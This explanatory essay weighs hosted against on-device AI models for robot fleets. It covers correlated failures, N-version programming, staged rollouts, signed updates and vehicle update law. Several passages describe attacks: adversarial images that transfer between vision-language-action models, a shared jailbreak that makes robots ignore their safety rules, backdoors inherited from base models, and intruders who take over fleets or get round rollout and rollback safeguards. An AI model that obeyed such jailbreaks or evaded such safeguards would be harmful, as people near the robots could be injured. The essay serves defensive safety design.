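| DJI Romo, server access, 2026 | Date uncertain | None reported | Automatic repairs on 8 and 10 February | Some other flaws remained |

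Waymo's quickest restrictions took a day or less, while the repairs took weeks or have yet to appear. The main reason is that a restriction requires less knowledge. On 20 April Waymo knew that a car had driven into floodwater on a fast road, which was enough for it to keep its other cars off such roads in heavy rain. To correct the cars' behaviour, its engineers had to work out why a car hadn't stopped after detecting the water.

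The company could also already limit its cars by weather and by map, which suited a danger tied to one type of weather and one type of road. School buses are harder to avoid because they stop all over a city twice a day. Kitchen robots would present the same difference. A host can block "lift pan" by removing one function, but if the model tends to move too fast near toddlers, the host would have to slow every robot down or stop the robots in every home with a small child. Owners would complain about that much sooner than about losing the pan function.

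Waymo's flood restriction reached 3,791 cars within a day, although each car had the model on board. Hosting the model centrally would have helped very little, which weakens one part of the case for hosting. Waymo could reach the cars this quickly because robotaxis are nearly always connected and the company owns them, which isn't true of most household robots.

A restriction also makes the repair harder to test once it is ready. While the filter stops every robot from handling pans, the host can't find out whether the new model handles them safely in real kitchens, so it has to lift the restriction for some robots. If it lets 500 of the 10,000 robots lift pans again, and the fault used to cause one burn in 100,000 hours, those robots would have to go 25 days without a burn before the host could be 95% confident that the new model was any better than the old one.

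## Whether identical models on separate robots fail independently

The 25-day estimate assumes that one burn does not make another more likely. Supporters of on-device models make the same assumption about whole fleets. This assumption usually holds on any one evening, even though every copy of the model has the same flaws.

### Shared flaws and simultaneous failures

A flaw in the weights does harm only when a robot meets a situation that triggers it. Suppose the model mishandles pans with steamed-up glass lids. All 10,000 robots would share this flaw, but at the rate used earlier, it would cause an average of only 2.4 burns a day across the fleet. If burns in different kitchens are independent, a day with ten or more should occur about once every 14 years.

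A central change can make every robot fail together, even if nothing unusual happens in any kitchen. If an engineer or an intruder sends a fleet of 10,000 robots a command to open their grippers, they all do so within the same minute. A robot that holds a hot pan for ten minutes a day has a 0.7% chance of holding one at that moment, so about 70 robots would drop hot pans.

Both dangers can exist wherever the weights are stored. Robots with a hosted model also encounter steamed-up lids one at a time. A central update can also send a bad change to models stored on the robots, although robots that install the change at different times won't all fail together. Robots that accept no remote changes or commands avoid the 70 falling pans, but they still have the flaw with the lids.

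### Triggers that many robots meet together

Separate robots can still fail together if they meet the same trigger at the same time. A storm can flood many streets in one afternoon, so cars with Waymo's flooding fault could drive into water all over a city, even though each runs its own copy of the software. Similarly, if kitchen robots handle hot pans for five times as long as usual on Christmas Day, the expected number of burns across the fleet would rise from 2.4 to 12, with most happening in the few hours before dinner.

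People can also create a common trigger. Suppose someone posts an instruction online that gets a robot to ignore its safety rules, and thousands of owners try it the same weekend. Running the model on each robot doesn't prevent this, because each owner enters the instruction at home. A central host could at least block the instruction for every robot after noticing the posts.

The same harmful instructions may even work on different models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested harmful text instructions on 16 models that read both images and text, as a robot's reasoning model does. Instructions developed on some of the models worked on others up to 100% of the time. They seemed to work better between models built on the same language model.

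Robots can also pass on mistakes without any change to their weights. Liu and colleagues list shared memory as one way an attack can spread beyond a single robot. If household robots pooled their notes about which surfaces can take a hot pan, one false note could mislead them all.

### How correlation changes the risk

Let N be the number of robots and p the probability that any one of them fails on a given day. The correlation between two robots, ρ, is 0 if a failure in one makes a failure in the other no more likely, and 1 if they always fail together. When every pair has the same correlation, the number of failures in a day has:

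Mean = Np

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The variance depends on ρ, but the mean doesn't, because expected values add up whether or not the events are correlated. Each robot contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and its correlation with each other robot adds ρp(1 − p). A fleet of 10,000 has nearly 100 million of these correlation terms, counting each pair once in each direction, so even a very small ρ can greatly increase the variance.

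The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shows how far a typical day is from the mean. For 10,000 robots with p = 0.001:

| ρ | Mean failures a day | Standard deviation | A fleet that would behave this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | Robots have unrelated accidents in separate homes |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 32 | About 7 robots fail on most days, and about 325 on the one day in 100 with a storm |
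| 1 | 10 | about 316 | No robot fails on 999 days in 1,000, and all 10,000 fail on the other |

Suppose each robot has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, and the correlation between any two robots' failures is 0.01. If one robot fails, another's chance of failing that day rises to 1.1%. Nobody would notice this by watching two robots, but in a fleet of 10,000, when one robot fails, about 110 others fail the same day on average, compared with 10 if failures were independent.

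Failures can also be correlated because the maker doesn't know whether a model is flawed. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would injure someone in 1% of homes over the robots' lifetime. The expected number of injuries is again 10, but the actual number will be either about 100 or zero. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.009, although the accidents caused by the flaw would be unrelated to one another. Identical models can therefore fail independently on a single day even though their failures over the product's lifetime are correlated.

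A maker that can repair its robots could prevent most of the 100 injuries after seeing the first few, because they would come one by one over years. But when 10,000 grippers open at once, nobody has time to prevent the other 69 burns after seeing the first pan fall.

### Average harm and rare disasters

Suppose a city can choose between two fleets of 10,000 robots. The on-device fleet causes 10 injuries a year in unrelated accidents. The hosted fleet causes 3, because the host repairs faults quickly, but each year there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that an intruder takes over every robot and injures 10,000 people. That risk adds an average of 5 injuries a year, for a total of 8.

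Someone who wants the lowest average harm should choose the hosted fleet, while someone who mainly wants to avoid a disaster should choose the on-device fleet, even if they agree on all the numbers. The 2003 paper on Windows was about the second concern, damage that arrives all at once.

The choice also depends on who bears the risk. A household has a 0.08% chance of an injury each year with the hosted fleet and a 0.1% chance with the on-device fleet, so it has a small reason to prefer hosting. But the city has to treat everyone who gets hurt, and an insurer that could easily pay for 10 burns a year might go bankrupt after 10,000 in one year.

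The disaster could overwhelm the city's hospitals, so counting injuries may also understate its harm. If every injury beyond the first 1,000 did ten times as much harm, the hosted fleet's average harm would equal about 49 ordinary injuries a year. Even a person who cares only about average harm would then prefer the on-device fleet.

The 1 in 2,000 chance is the least well-supported number in this comparison. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the hosted fleet averages 13 injuries a year and does worse on both counts. No robot company has run a large fleet long enough to tell from experience which chance is closer to the truth.

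### Programs that people wrote separately

Giving robots different models might keep them from sharing flaws. Software engineers have tried a similar idea called N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently, because most of them are then very unlikely to be wrong about the same input.

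In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students had instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that they trusted.

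Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so taking the same class doesn't explain them.

A better explanation is that some parts of the problem were harder than others. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, but the first program failed on every input that made the second one fail.

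Algirdas Avizienis, an advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment's programmers were students, the task was small, and the development process was too casual. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics had not tested for independence. A later study led by NASA tested 20 programs from four universities, written under a development process much like the one the critics favoured, and also found that the programs did not fail independently.

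The objection about size is harder to answer. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that the result might not extend to other programs.

Voting still reduced failures about 17-fold. According to the reply, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three, voting by majority, failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs.

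AI systems learn from much of the same text, so they might repeat each other's mistakes even more than students do. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Agents running models from several companies produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs used the same wrong method to find the smallest circle around three points.

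Voting also helped here, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. A majority vote can overrule one very bad program but can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

Programs with different code can also fail on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, and 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. For this reason, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses separate measures for how much the programs' code differs and whether they fail on the same inputs.

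Testing may never show that two systems are independent enough for the most dangerous jobs. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. American aviation authorities, for example, expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule used for the hospital's 3,000 trips, a robot maker would need three billion hours without a joint failure to be 95% confident of meeting that standard. A fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate those hours.

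### Images that mislead more than one robot model

Different robot models can also share flaws because developers often build new models from old ones. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an image that misleads one vision-language-action model (VLA) also misleads others. Both teams designed their images using OpenVLA, whose weights are public, and then showed them to other models that controlled simulated robot arms. The success rates are averages over several groups of tasks.

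| Models tested | Relation to OpenVLA | Success without the image | Success with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all tasks (Lu and colleagues) | Built from it with a newer training recipe | 98% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four specialised versions (Lu and colleagues) | Built from it, each for one group of tasks | 97% | 44% |
| π0 (Lu and colleagues) | Different design and training data | 92% | 86% |
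| OpenVLA, three other versions (Fu and colleagues) | Same model, fine-tuned for other tasks | 71% | 0.1% |
| UniVLA, four versions (Fu and colleagues) | Represents movements differently | 95% | 26% |
| CronusVLA, four versions (Fu and colleagues) | Uses several camera frames at once | 92% | 79% |

Fine-tuning, which means further training on particular tasks, gave little reliable protection. The three other versions of OpenVLA almost never succeeded, and even the specialised OpenVLA-OFT versions failed more than half the time. π0 and CronusVLA were affected much less. A different design did not always protect a model, though, as UniVLA's success rate fell by more than half overall. One version of UniVLA still succeeded 75% of the time and another never succeeded.

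These are close to worst cases, because the researchers designed the images to do as much damage as possible. The effect was weaker when Lu and colleagues designed their image using recordings of real robots, with OpenVLA-OFT's all-task version succeeding 40% of the time instead of 6%. They also tried three tasks on a real robot, three times each. The robot failed every time with the image in view, but nine trials are too few to give a reliable rate.

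The tests also don't show that robots would fail simultaneously. An image on one fridge affects one robot. It would trigger failures in many robots only if it appeared in many kitchens, for example on the packaging of a popular food.

Hosted models with secret weights can share these weaknesses too. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes images that researchers designed using two methods, without access to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or Claude 3.5, and then tested on all three. Both methods worked, but about 20% and 30% less often than on models the researchers knew more about. All three models are now old, so the rates may differ for current ones.

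Someone could also plant a flaw. Gong and colleagues warn that a hidden flaw in a base model can pass into the robots that companies build from it. If ten competing manufacturers each fine-tuned the same base model, all of their robots could inherit the flaw.

The evidence on everyday mistakes is more mixed. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports that every model tested on one kind of robot arm tended to repeat useless movements or lose its grip, but that some recovered far better than others. *FailureSpot* (2026) notes that different VLAs tend to fail in different ways. Both papers compare types of mistake, but two models prone to dropping pans could still drop them on different days, so we can't infer ρ from these findings.

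### What different versions cost

Real fleets are rarely uniform. Their robots may have different cameras, fine-tuning or software versions, and each difference can make their failures less correlated, but it also makes flaws harder to fix.

Robots with different hardware might see the same scene differently. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed misleading images for several of these models. The failure rate rose by about 75 percentage points for OpenVLA, which uses one main camera, and by 31 for π0, which also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. The models differ in many other ways, so the extra camera may not be the reason for the gap. A maker that sells some robots with each camera arrangement would have to test every repair on both.

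Fine-tuning has a similar drawback. Xu and colleagues partly repaired OpenVLA by retraining only the part that processes images. Failures with the misleading image fell from 100% to about 66%, while failures without it rose by 1.6 percentage points. The retrained part worked with the rest of the model unchanged, so a maker could send it to every robot that still used the original model, but it might not work with a copy that a restaurant had fine-tuned.

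When robots run different versions of a model, a bad update does less damage because robots that haven't installed it keep working, but those robots also keep their old faults. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) examined how 13 general-purpose models failed when they wrote code to control robots. Earlier models in the Qwen family often made the same kinds of geometry mistake, which affected between 47% and 82% of their calculations. A fleet that mixed several of those versions would have made many errors, often of the same kinds.

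Using several models can even increase average harm. In the earlier example, with one model on all 10,000 robots and a five-day repair, the hot-pan fault caused 15 burns. Suppose the company instead uses five models, each on 2,000 robots and each with a different fault of that kind. Each fault still causes three burns before the company notices it, but noticing now takes about six days instead of 30 hours. Each fault then causes another 2.4 burns during the repair, which brings the total for all five to 27.

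In return, a fault or bad update in one model can affect at most 2,000 robots. In the extreme case, all the robots with the same model fail together, with the same 0.1% chance as before. If the five models fail independently, the mean number of failed robots stays at 10, but the standard deviation falls from 316 to 141. If the models share a fault, as many of the students' programs did, the company gets much less of this benefit and must repair all five models.

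Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N independent versions of a program traditionally cost about N times as much as one, but that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. The saving is probably smaller for VLAs, because developers still have to collect robot data and test each model on physical robots.

A host can use several models as well, for example by serving one to half its robots and another to the rest. Both models would still depend on the same accounts and servers, so an intruder who controlled them could reach every robot.

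Another option is to put two different models in each robot and have it act only when they agree. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software that used two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Stopping is safe for a train that has room to stop. But if a robot's models disagree about where to put a hot pan, the robot is still holding it, so its maker has to decide in advance what the robot should do next.

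## Whether the central channel can be made safer without losing its speed

A company can keep the power to repair all its robots at once and still limit the damage from one bad change. It can try each change on a few robots first, require several signatures on it, or let its servers restrict robots but not steer them. Most of these precautions take time, and in the hot-pan example each extra day before the fault is fixed leads to 2.4 more burns.

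### Trying a change on a few robots

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small group of robots, waits, and continues only if no fault appears. A host can do this without installing anything on the robots. For example, it can use the new model to answer requests from 100 of its 10,000 robots and the old model to answer the rest. If the new model makes robots drop pans, only those 100 are affected.

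When the change is a repair, the robots outside the first group keep the old fault while they wait. Let λ be the old fault's rate and N the number of robots, as before, and let S be the length of the first stage. Waiting costs about λNS harmful events. Now let q be the chance that the repair has a fault of its own, μ the rate of that new fault, and R the time the company needs to notice and reverse it. If the company releases the repair to everyone at once, the new fault causes qμNR harmful events on average. Staging prevents nearly all of them, provided the fault appears during the first stage. N cancels, so staging is better when:

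qμR > λS

This holds only for small q, because it ignores the cases where the repair turns out to be faulty and waiting costs nothing.

Suppose q is 1%, R is two hours, S is 24 hours and λ is one burn per 100,000 robot-hours. Waiting leads to 2.4 burns across the fleet. If the new fault would cause one burn per 1,000 robot-hours (μ = 0.001), an immediate release causes 0.2 burns on average, so the company should release at once. If the fault would cause one burn every ten robot-hours (μ = 0.1), the average rises to 20 burns and the company should stage the release. Both choices lead to the same number of burns when the fault would cause about one per 83 robot-hours.

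These figures are averages. With μ at 0.1, an immediate release usually does no harm, but it has a 1% chance of causing 2,000 burns in two hours. Someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters would start staging at a lower rate than the formula gives.

The break-even point moves a long way when one assumption changes:

| What changes | Staging is better if the new fault causes more than |
|---|---|
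| Nothing | 1 burn per 83 robot-hours |
| Engineers rush the repair, and q rises to 10% | 1 burn per 830 robot-hours |
| Noticing and reversing the fault takes 24 hours | 1 burn per 1,000 robot-hours |
| A filter already prevents nine in ten of the old burns | 1 burn per 830 robot-hours |
| Attackers exploit the old flaw, and λ rises to 1 per 1,000 hours | 1.2 burns per robot-hour |

The second and last rows conflict when attackers know about a flaw. Google explains in a book chapter on recovering from failures that a quick rollout is more likely to beat the attackers but leaves less time for testing, so a company might spread a serious bug everywhere. CrowdStrike chose speed for its threat files in order to beat attackers. Delaying a change that only adds a feature doesn't cause any burns, so a company has no safety reason to release it to everyone at once.

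A smaller first group takes longer to reveal a fault. If μ is 0.001 burns per robot per hour, a group of 100 robots has a burn every ten hours on average. If engineers need three burns to recognise a pattern, there is a 57% chance that a one-day stage ends before the third. A group of 1,000 would reach three burns in about three hours. But if μ is 0.1 and engineers take two hours to react, those 1,000 robots would cause 200 burns in that time, compared with 20 for the smaller group. The company can get much of the smaller group's safety and the larger group's speed by starting with 100 robots for a few hours, which reveals the worst faults, and then moving to 1,000.

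The third row of the table therefore favours staging less than it seems to. A fault that takes a day to notice among 10,000 robots will probably not show up among 100 in the same time. Even a longer trial might have missed the flattery in GPT-4o, because users liked it. A trial in a dry week also wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only in floods.

Releasing updates in stages gives little protection against an attacker who controls the rollout system and can skip the stages. Even if the robots enforce the wait between stages, the attacker can write a malicious update that does nothing until every robot has it.

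### Going back to the old version

Rollback shortens R, as long as the old version still works. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* explains that the old software must be able to read data the new software has saved. If a new planner stores its notes about each kitchen in a new format, the old planner may not be able to read the note that a toddler lives there. A rollback may also bring back security flaws that the new version had fixed.

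A robot with an on-device model can return to an earlier version by itself. balena's *Rollbacks*, a guide to software for connected devices, describes health tests that run once a minute for 15 minutes after an operating system update. If they fail, the device returns to its previous version. A separate mechanism counts failed starts, in case an update leaves the device unable to run any tests. CentOS's *Handling unattended updates* explains that vehicles need something similar because nobody can choose the old version from a menu on a car's built-in computers, as a desktop user can.

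Such a system could have restored many of the computers that crashed repeatedly after CrowdStrike's update, if it had also covered small data files. It wouldn't detect the fault in a robot that starts normally, passes every test and drops a pan the following week. The company would have to recognise that fault from reports and order the rollback itself.

An attacker can also use rollback to send robots an old version with known flaws. The usual defence is to make robots reject any version older than the one they have. To return to old weights, the company then has to sign them again as a new release. It can prepare that release in advance to save time, but an intruder might be able to send it to the robots too.

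### Updates that need several keys

A digital signature lets a robot check that a file came from the holder of a secret key. If the company has only one key, a thief who gets it can sign a malicious model that every robot will install. The Update Framework, an open-source design for update systems, is built on the assumption that keys will sometimes be stolen. Its *Security* page recommends using several keys and requiring a minimum number of signatures, such as two out of three. It also recommends a quick way to replace stolen keys and trust that expires unless someone renews it.

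If each of three keys has a 1% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least two thefts that year is about 0.03%. Independence matters as much here as it does for robots, because one attack might take all three keys if they are on laptops that the same administrator manages.

Expiry dates help against an attacker who blocks a repair by repeatedly sending the robot an old, correctly signed file. Once that file expires, the robot can detect a problem. It still doesn't have the repair, so it needs a rule for what to do next, such as not handling pans.

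Signing keys are safest offline, on a device kept in a safe, but this slows down every decision that needs them. The Linux Foundation's slides *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) says earlier systems could either tailor updates to each vehicle on demand or withstand the theft of keys, but not both. Uptane, a version of The Update Framework for vehicles, does both by using two servers. The image repository holds a list of all genuine updates, signed with offline keys. The director repository uses online keys to tell each vehicle which update to install, and the vehicle checks that instruction against the list.

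Uptane suggests that its design could extend to connected devices and drones. If a robot company used it, an intruder who took over the director could withhold a repair or choose genuine updates that don't work together, but would need control of both servers to make robots install new malicious weights. The Uptane standard assumes that an attacker may control either server but not both.

The standard also excludes malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build the software. If an intruder alters the weights before the company signs them, every signature will be valid. Signatures also can't catch the company's own mistakes, such as OpenAI's flattering model, which was a genuine release.

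These signed-update designs protect on-device models better than hosted ones, because they protect files that a robot installs, and a robot never installs a hosted model. The host can make its own servers reject weights that lack two signatures, which would stop someone with one stolen login from replacing the model. But an intruder who controls the servers that answer the robots can send harmful commands without changing the weights. Checking that a command came from the host would not stop this, because the harmful commands do come from the host's servers.

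### Approval by more than one person

Requiring two people to approve each change to a hosted model can stop an employee who acts alone, an intruder with one ordinary login, and some simple mistakes. It works only if no administrator can switch the requirement off, because anyone who stole an administrator's login could then switch it off too.

Requiring two approvals helps less when everyone makes the same mistake, or when the approvers dismiss their testers' doubts, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It also can't stop a government or a chief executive who can give orders to both approvers.

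The delay does little harm for most repairs. If the second person takes an hour to respond, the old hot-pan fault causes another 0.1 burns on average, whereas a bad release that is causing ten burns an hour causes ten more. A company could therefore require two people to approve new behaviour but let one person stop it.

In the earlier example of a city choosing a fleet, suppose that requiring several keys and approvals cut the yearly chance of a takeover from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000. The hosted fleet's average would fall from eight injuries a year to 3.5, compared with ten for the on-device fleet. Even someone who counts every injury beyond the first 1,000 as ten would then prefer the hosted fleet. But no published measurements show how much these precautions reduce the risk of a takeover for robot fleets.

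### Restricting at once, changing in stages

The two-person rule suggests treating restrictions differently from other changes. A central server could be allowed to restrict every robot immediately, while new weights, instructions and abilities would go through several approvals and a staged rollout. This would still allow Waymo's flood restriction, which reached its cars on the day of the incident.

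The robot's own software has to enforce the division. It might require one signature on a message that lowers its top speed from 1 metre per second to 0.5, but two on a message that raises it to 2 metres per second. Lifting a restriction would count as new behaviour, because it restores an ability that may still be faulty.

Some rules that look like restrictions can make a machine move when it should stop. Waymo's rule against blocking school buses made some of its cars drive past them. Forbidding a robot to stand still in a doorway could similarly make it walk into someone. A safer definition of a restriction would let the server remove tasks or tighten limits on speed and force, but never forbid the robot to stop.

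This division also lets the host be more careful with the repair. While a filter prevents nine in ten of the old burns, as in the table above, the host has time to lift it for a small group first and test the new model properly.

In a related proposal, Ando (2026) argues in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* that robot AI should divide authority over safety among the cloud, nearby servers and the robot, with the model proposing actions under an "Action Proposal Contract".

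The delivery-robot company Avride gives its hosted model even less power. Nefedov (2026), who runs Avride's delivery business, explains in *Context is king* that hundreds of the company's robots drive along pavements using onboard models. Every few seconds, each robot blurs the faces and number plates in a camera image and sends it to a vision-language model in the cloud. That model checks for situations listed in its instructions, such as a crime scene or wet cement, and alerts a human assistant, who can watch the robot's live video. The cloud model doesn't steer the robots. Nefedov says that steering from the cloud would make safety depend on the network and its delays.

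Avride can add a new danger to those instructions and have the model look for it across the fleet at once. If an engineer makes a mistake, the model misses some dangers or raises false alarms, while the robots keep driving as before. If 500 robots each sent an image every five seconds, the model would process 100 images a second, and one false alarm per 1,000 images would mean a false alert every ten seconds. Assistants might start to ignore the alerts. An assistant can also make the wrong decision, as Waymo's remote worker did with the school bus.

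The arrangement is too slow for some dangers. A robot moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second covers seven metres between images taken five seconds apart, which is far enough to reach the wet cement. Nefedov doesn't say how many accidents the alerts have prevented. Avride eventually plans to run this model on the robots themselves. The model would then work without the network, but changes to its instructions would take longer to reach robots that are offline.

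A household robot could use a similar arrangement with a stronger veto. Its onboard model would plan where to put the pan, and a hosted model could reject the plan but not replace it. The robot would lose the hosted model's better planning.

### When stopping is the danger

An intruder who can only restrict robots can still do harm. If a fleet of 10,000 household robots freezes at once, about 70 will be holding a hot pan, perhaps over a child or a gas flame. Uptane's list of attackers' goals ranks disabling a vehicle just below taking control of it and above blocking its updates. A criminal could demand money to restart a fleet, or stop a hospital's robots during an emergency.

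Allowing the host only to restrict its robots also leaves part of the political problem unsolved, because a government could order the host to disable them without being able to steer them.

Better-designed restrictions would reduce the harm. A robot could put down whatever it is holding before it stops, and a humanoid could sit down before it cuts power to its motors. The robot has to do this with its own onboard model, because the server may be the source of the attack. Blocking one task, such as lifting pans, is also less dangerous than stopping the robot.

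A company could let one engineer block a task across the fleet but require a second engineer's approval to stop more than a tenth of the robots within an hour. If a faulty release is causing ten burns an hour and the second engineer takes 15 minutes to respond, the delay leads to two or three more burns. Restrictions could also lapse after a day unless a second person renews them. That limits how long an intruder can disable the fleet, but if the company forgets to renew a genuine restriction, the fault it blocked will return.

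### Limits inside the robot

Safeguards on the robot can hold even when the central channel fails. A controller that caps the arm's speed and force applies the cap to an intruder's commands as well as the host's. Several papers from 2026 argue for combining such limits with checks on the robot's plans. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible design. One layer monitors what the robot perceives, plans and does. A second layer intervenes through a decision gate, which rejects unsafe plans and requests new ones, and an action gate, which blocks or changes commands that would violate a physical limit.

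The robot needs both gates because each misses dangers the other can detect. Kim and colleagues give the example of handing someone a knife. The arm may move slowly, touch nobody and stay within every force limit, so a physical filter would not intervene. Detecting the danger requires a model that recognises the knife and the situation. But such a model is usually too slow to prevent a collision, and unfamiliar scenes or deliberate attacks can cause it to make mistakes.

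A filter that reads only the text of an instruction may miss a physical danger, such as a hot pan left within a toddler's reach. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that an instruction can contain no harmful words and still lead to a dangerous action. It recommends checking proposed actions against physical limits and context, with hardware safeguards to block unsafe commands. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) also calls for layered safeguards that take context into account, because people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions.

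*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses a robot whose planner runs on another company's servers. It treats the hosted model as an "untrusted advisor" whose plans may be wrong or malicious. One of the attacks it traces succeeds because nothing between the user's instruction and the robot's motors independently checks the plan's meaning.

An onboard decision gate would provide that check, but like any on-device model, it has to be small enough for the robot's computer. If its developers built it from the same base model as the planner, one misleading image might fool both. The gate may also need repairs. Kim and colleagues want safeguards that engineers can update separately and that the main model can't bypass. If those updates arrive through the same central channel, an intruder can loosen the safeguards before sending a harmful command.

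Separate keys for the safeguards would make this harder. A maker could also build some limits into the hardware, for example by choosing motors too weak to crush a hand. No remote command can change those limits, even to fix a flaw, and a robot with weak motors may not be able to lift a full pot.

### What vehicle law requires

Countries that apply the UN's vehicle approval rules already regulate software updates. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that can receive updates. The United States doesn't use this approval system, so the regulation didn't govern Waymo's repairs there.

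A manufacturer's update process needs a certificate, which is valid for up to three years. Before issuing an update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it, confirm that it is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects any system that regulators have approved. The manufacturer must also protect the update against tampering and record that it passed its tests. Changes to settings count as updates, so these duties apply even to a small configuration file.

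For wireless updates, the vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation. If the installation fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a "safe state", which the regulation defines as a mode without an unreasonable level of risk. Before an update runs, the manufacturer must be able to tell users what it is for and what it changes, and afterwards whether it succeeded. The manufacturer must also prevent anyone from driving the vehicle during the installation if that might be unsafe.

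These rules would catch an update that leaves a car unable to start. They do less about one that installs correctly but makes the car pass school buses, because the duty to restore the old version applies to failed installations. The technical requirements don't include several keys, a second person's approval, or a staged rollout like the 12-day one Waymo chose for its school-bus repair.

Amendments to UN Regulation No. 156 became binding on 4 June 2026 (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026), but they appear to leave these gaps open. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes the proposed changes as concerning the identification numbers that manufacturers give their software.

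A newer regulation deals more directly with how automated vehicles behave after a change. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, then monitor them in service and report what they find. Such monitoring could reveal a fault like the one with school buses, but only after it had occurred in some cars.

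Household robots fall outside both regulations. The new one covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Delivery robots may get their own category later, according to a UN status report that GlobalAutoRegs summarises in *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

No rule comparable to Regulation No. 156 appears to cover changes to a hosted robot model, although general laws on machinery, product safety and AI may apply to some of them, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require security updates. Extending Regulation No. 156 to robots might not be enough. It defines an update as a package used to upgrade software to a new version, and its duties concern what happens when a vehicle installs one. A host that changes its planner sends the robot no package. Read literally, many of the duties would not apply to a company that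 changes the behaviour of 10,000 robots on its own server, though they would apply if it updated the robots one by one.
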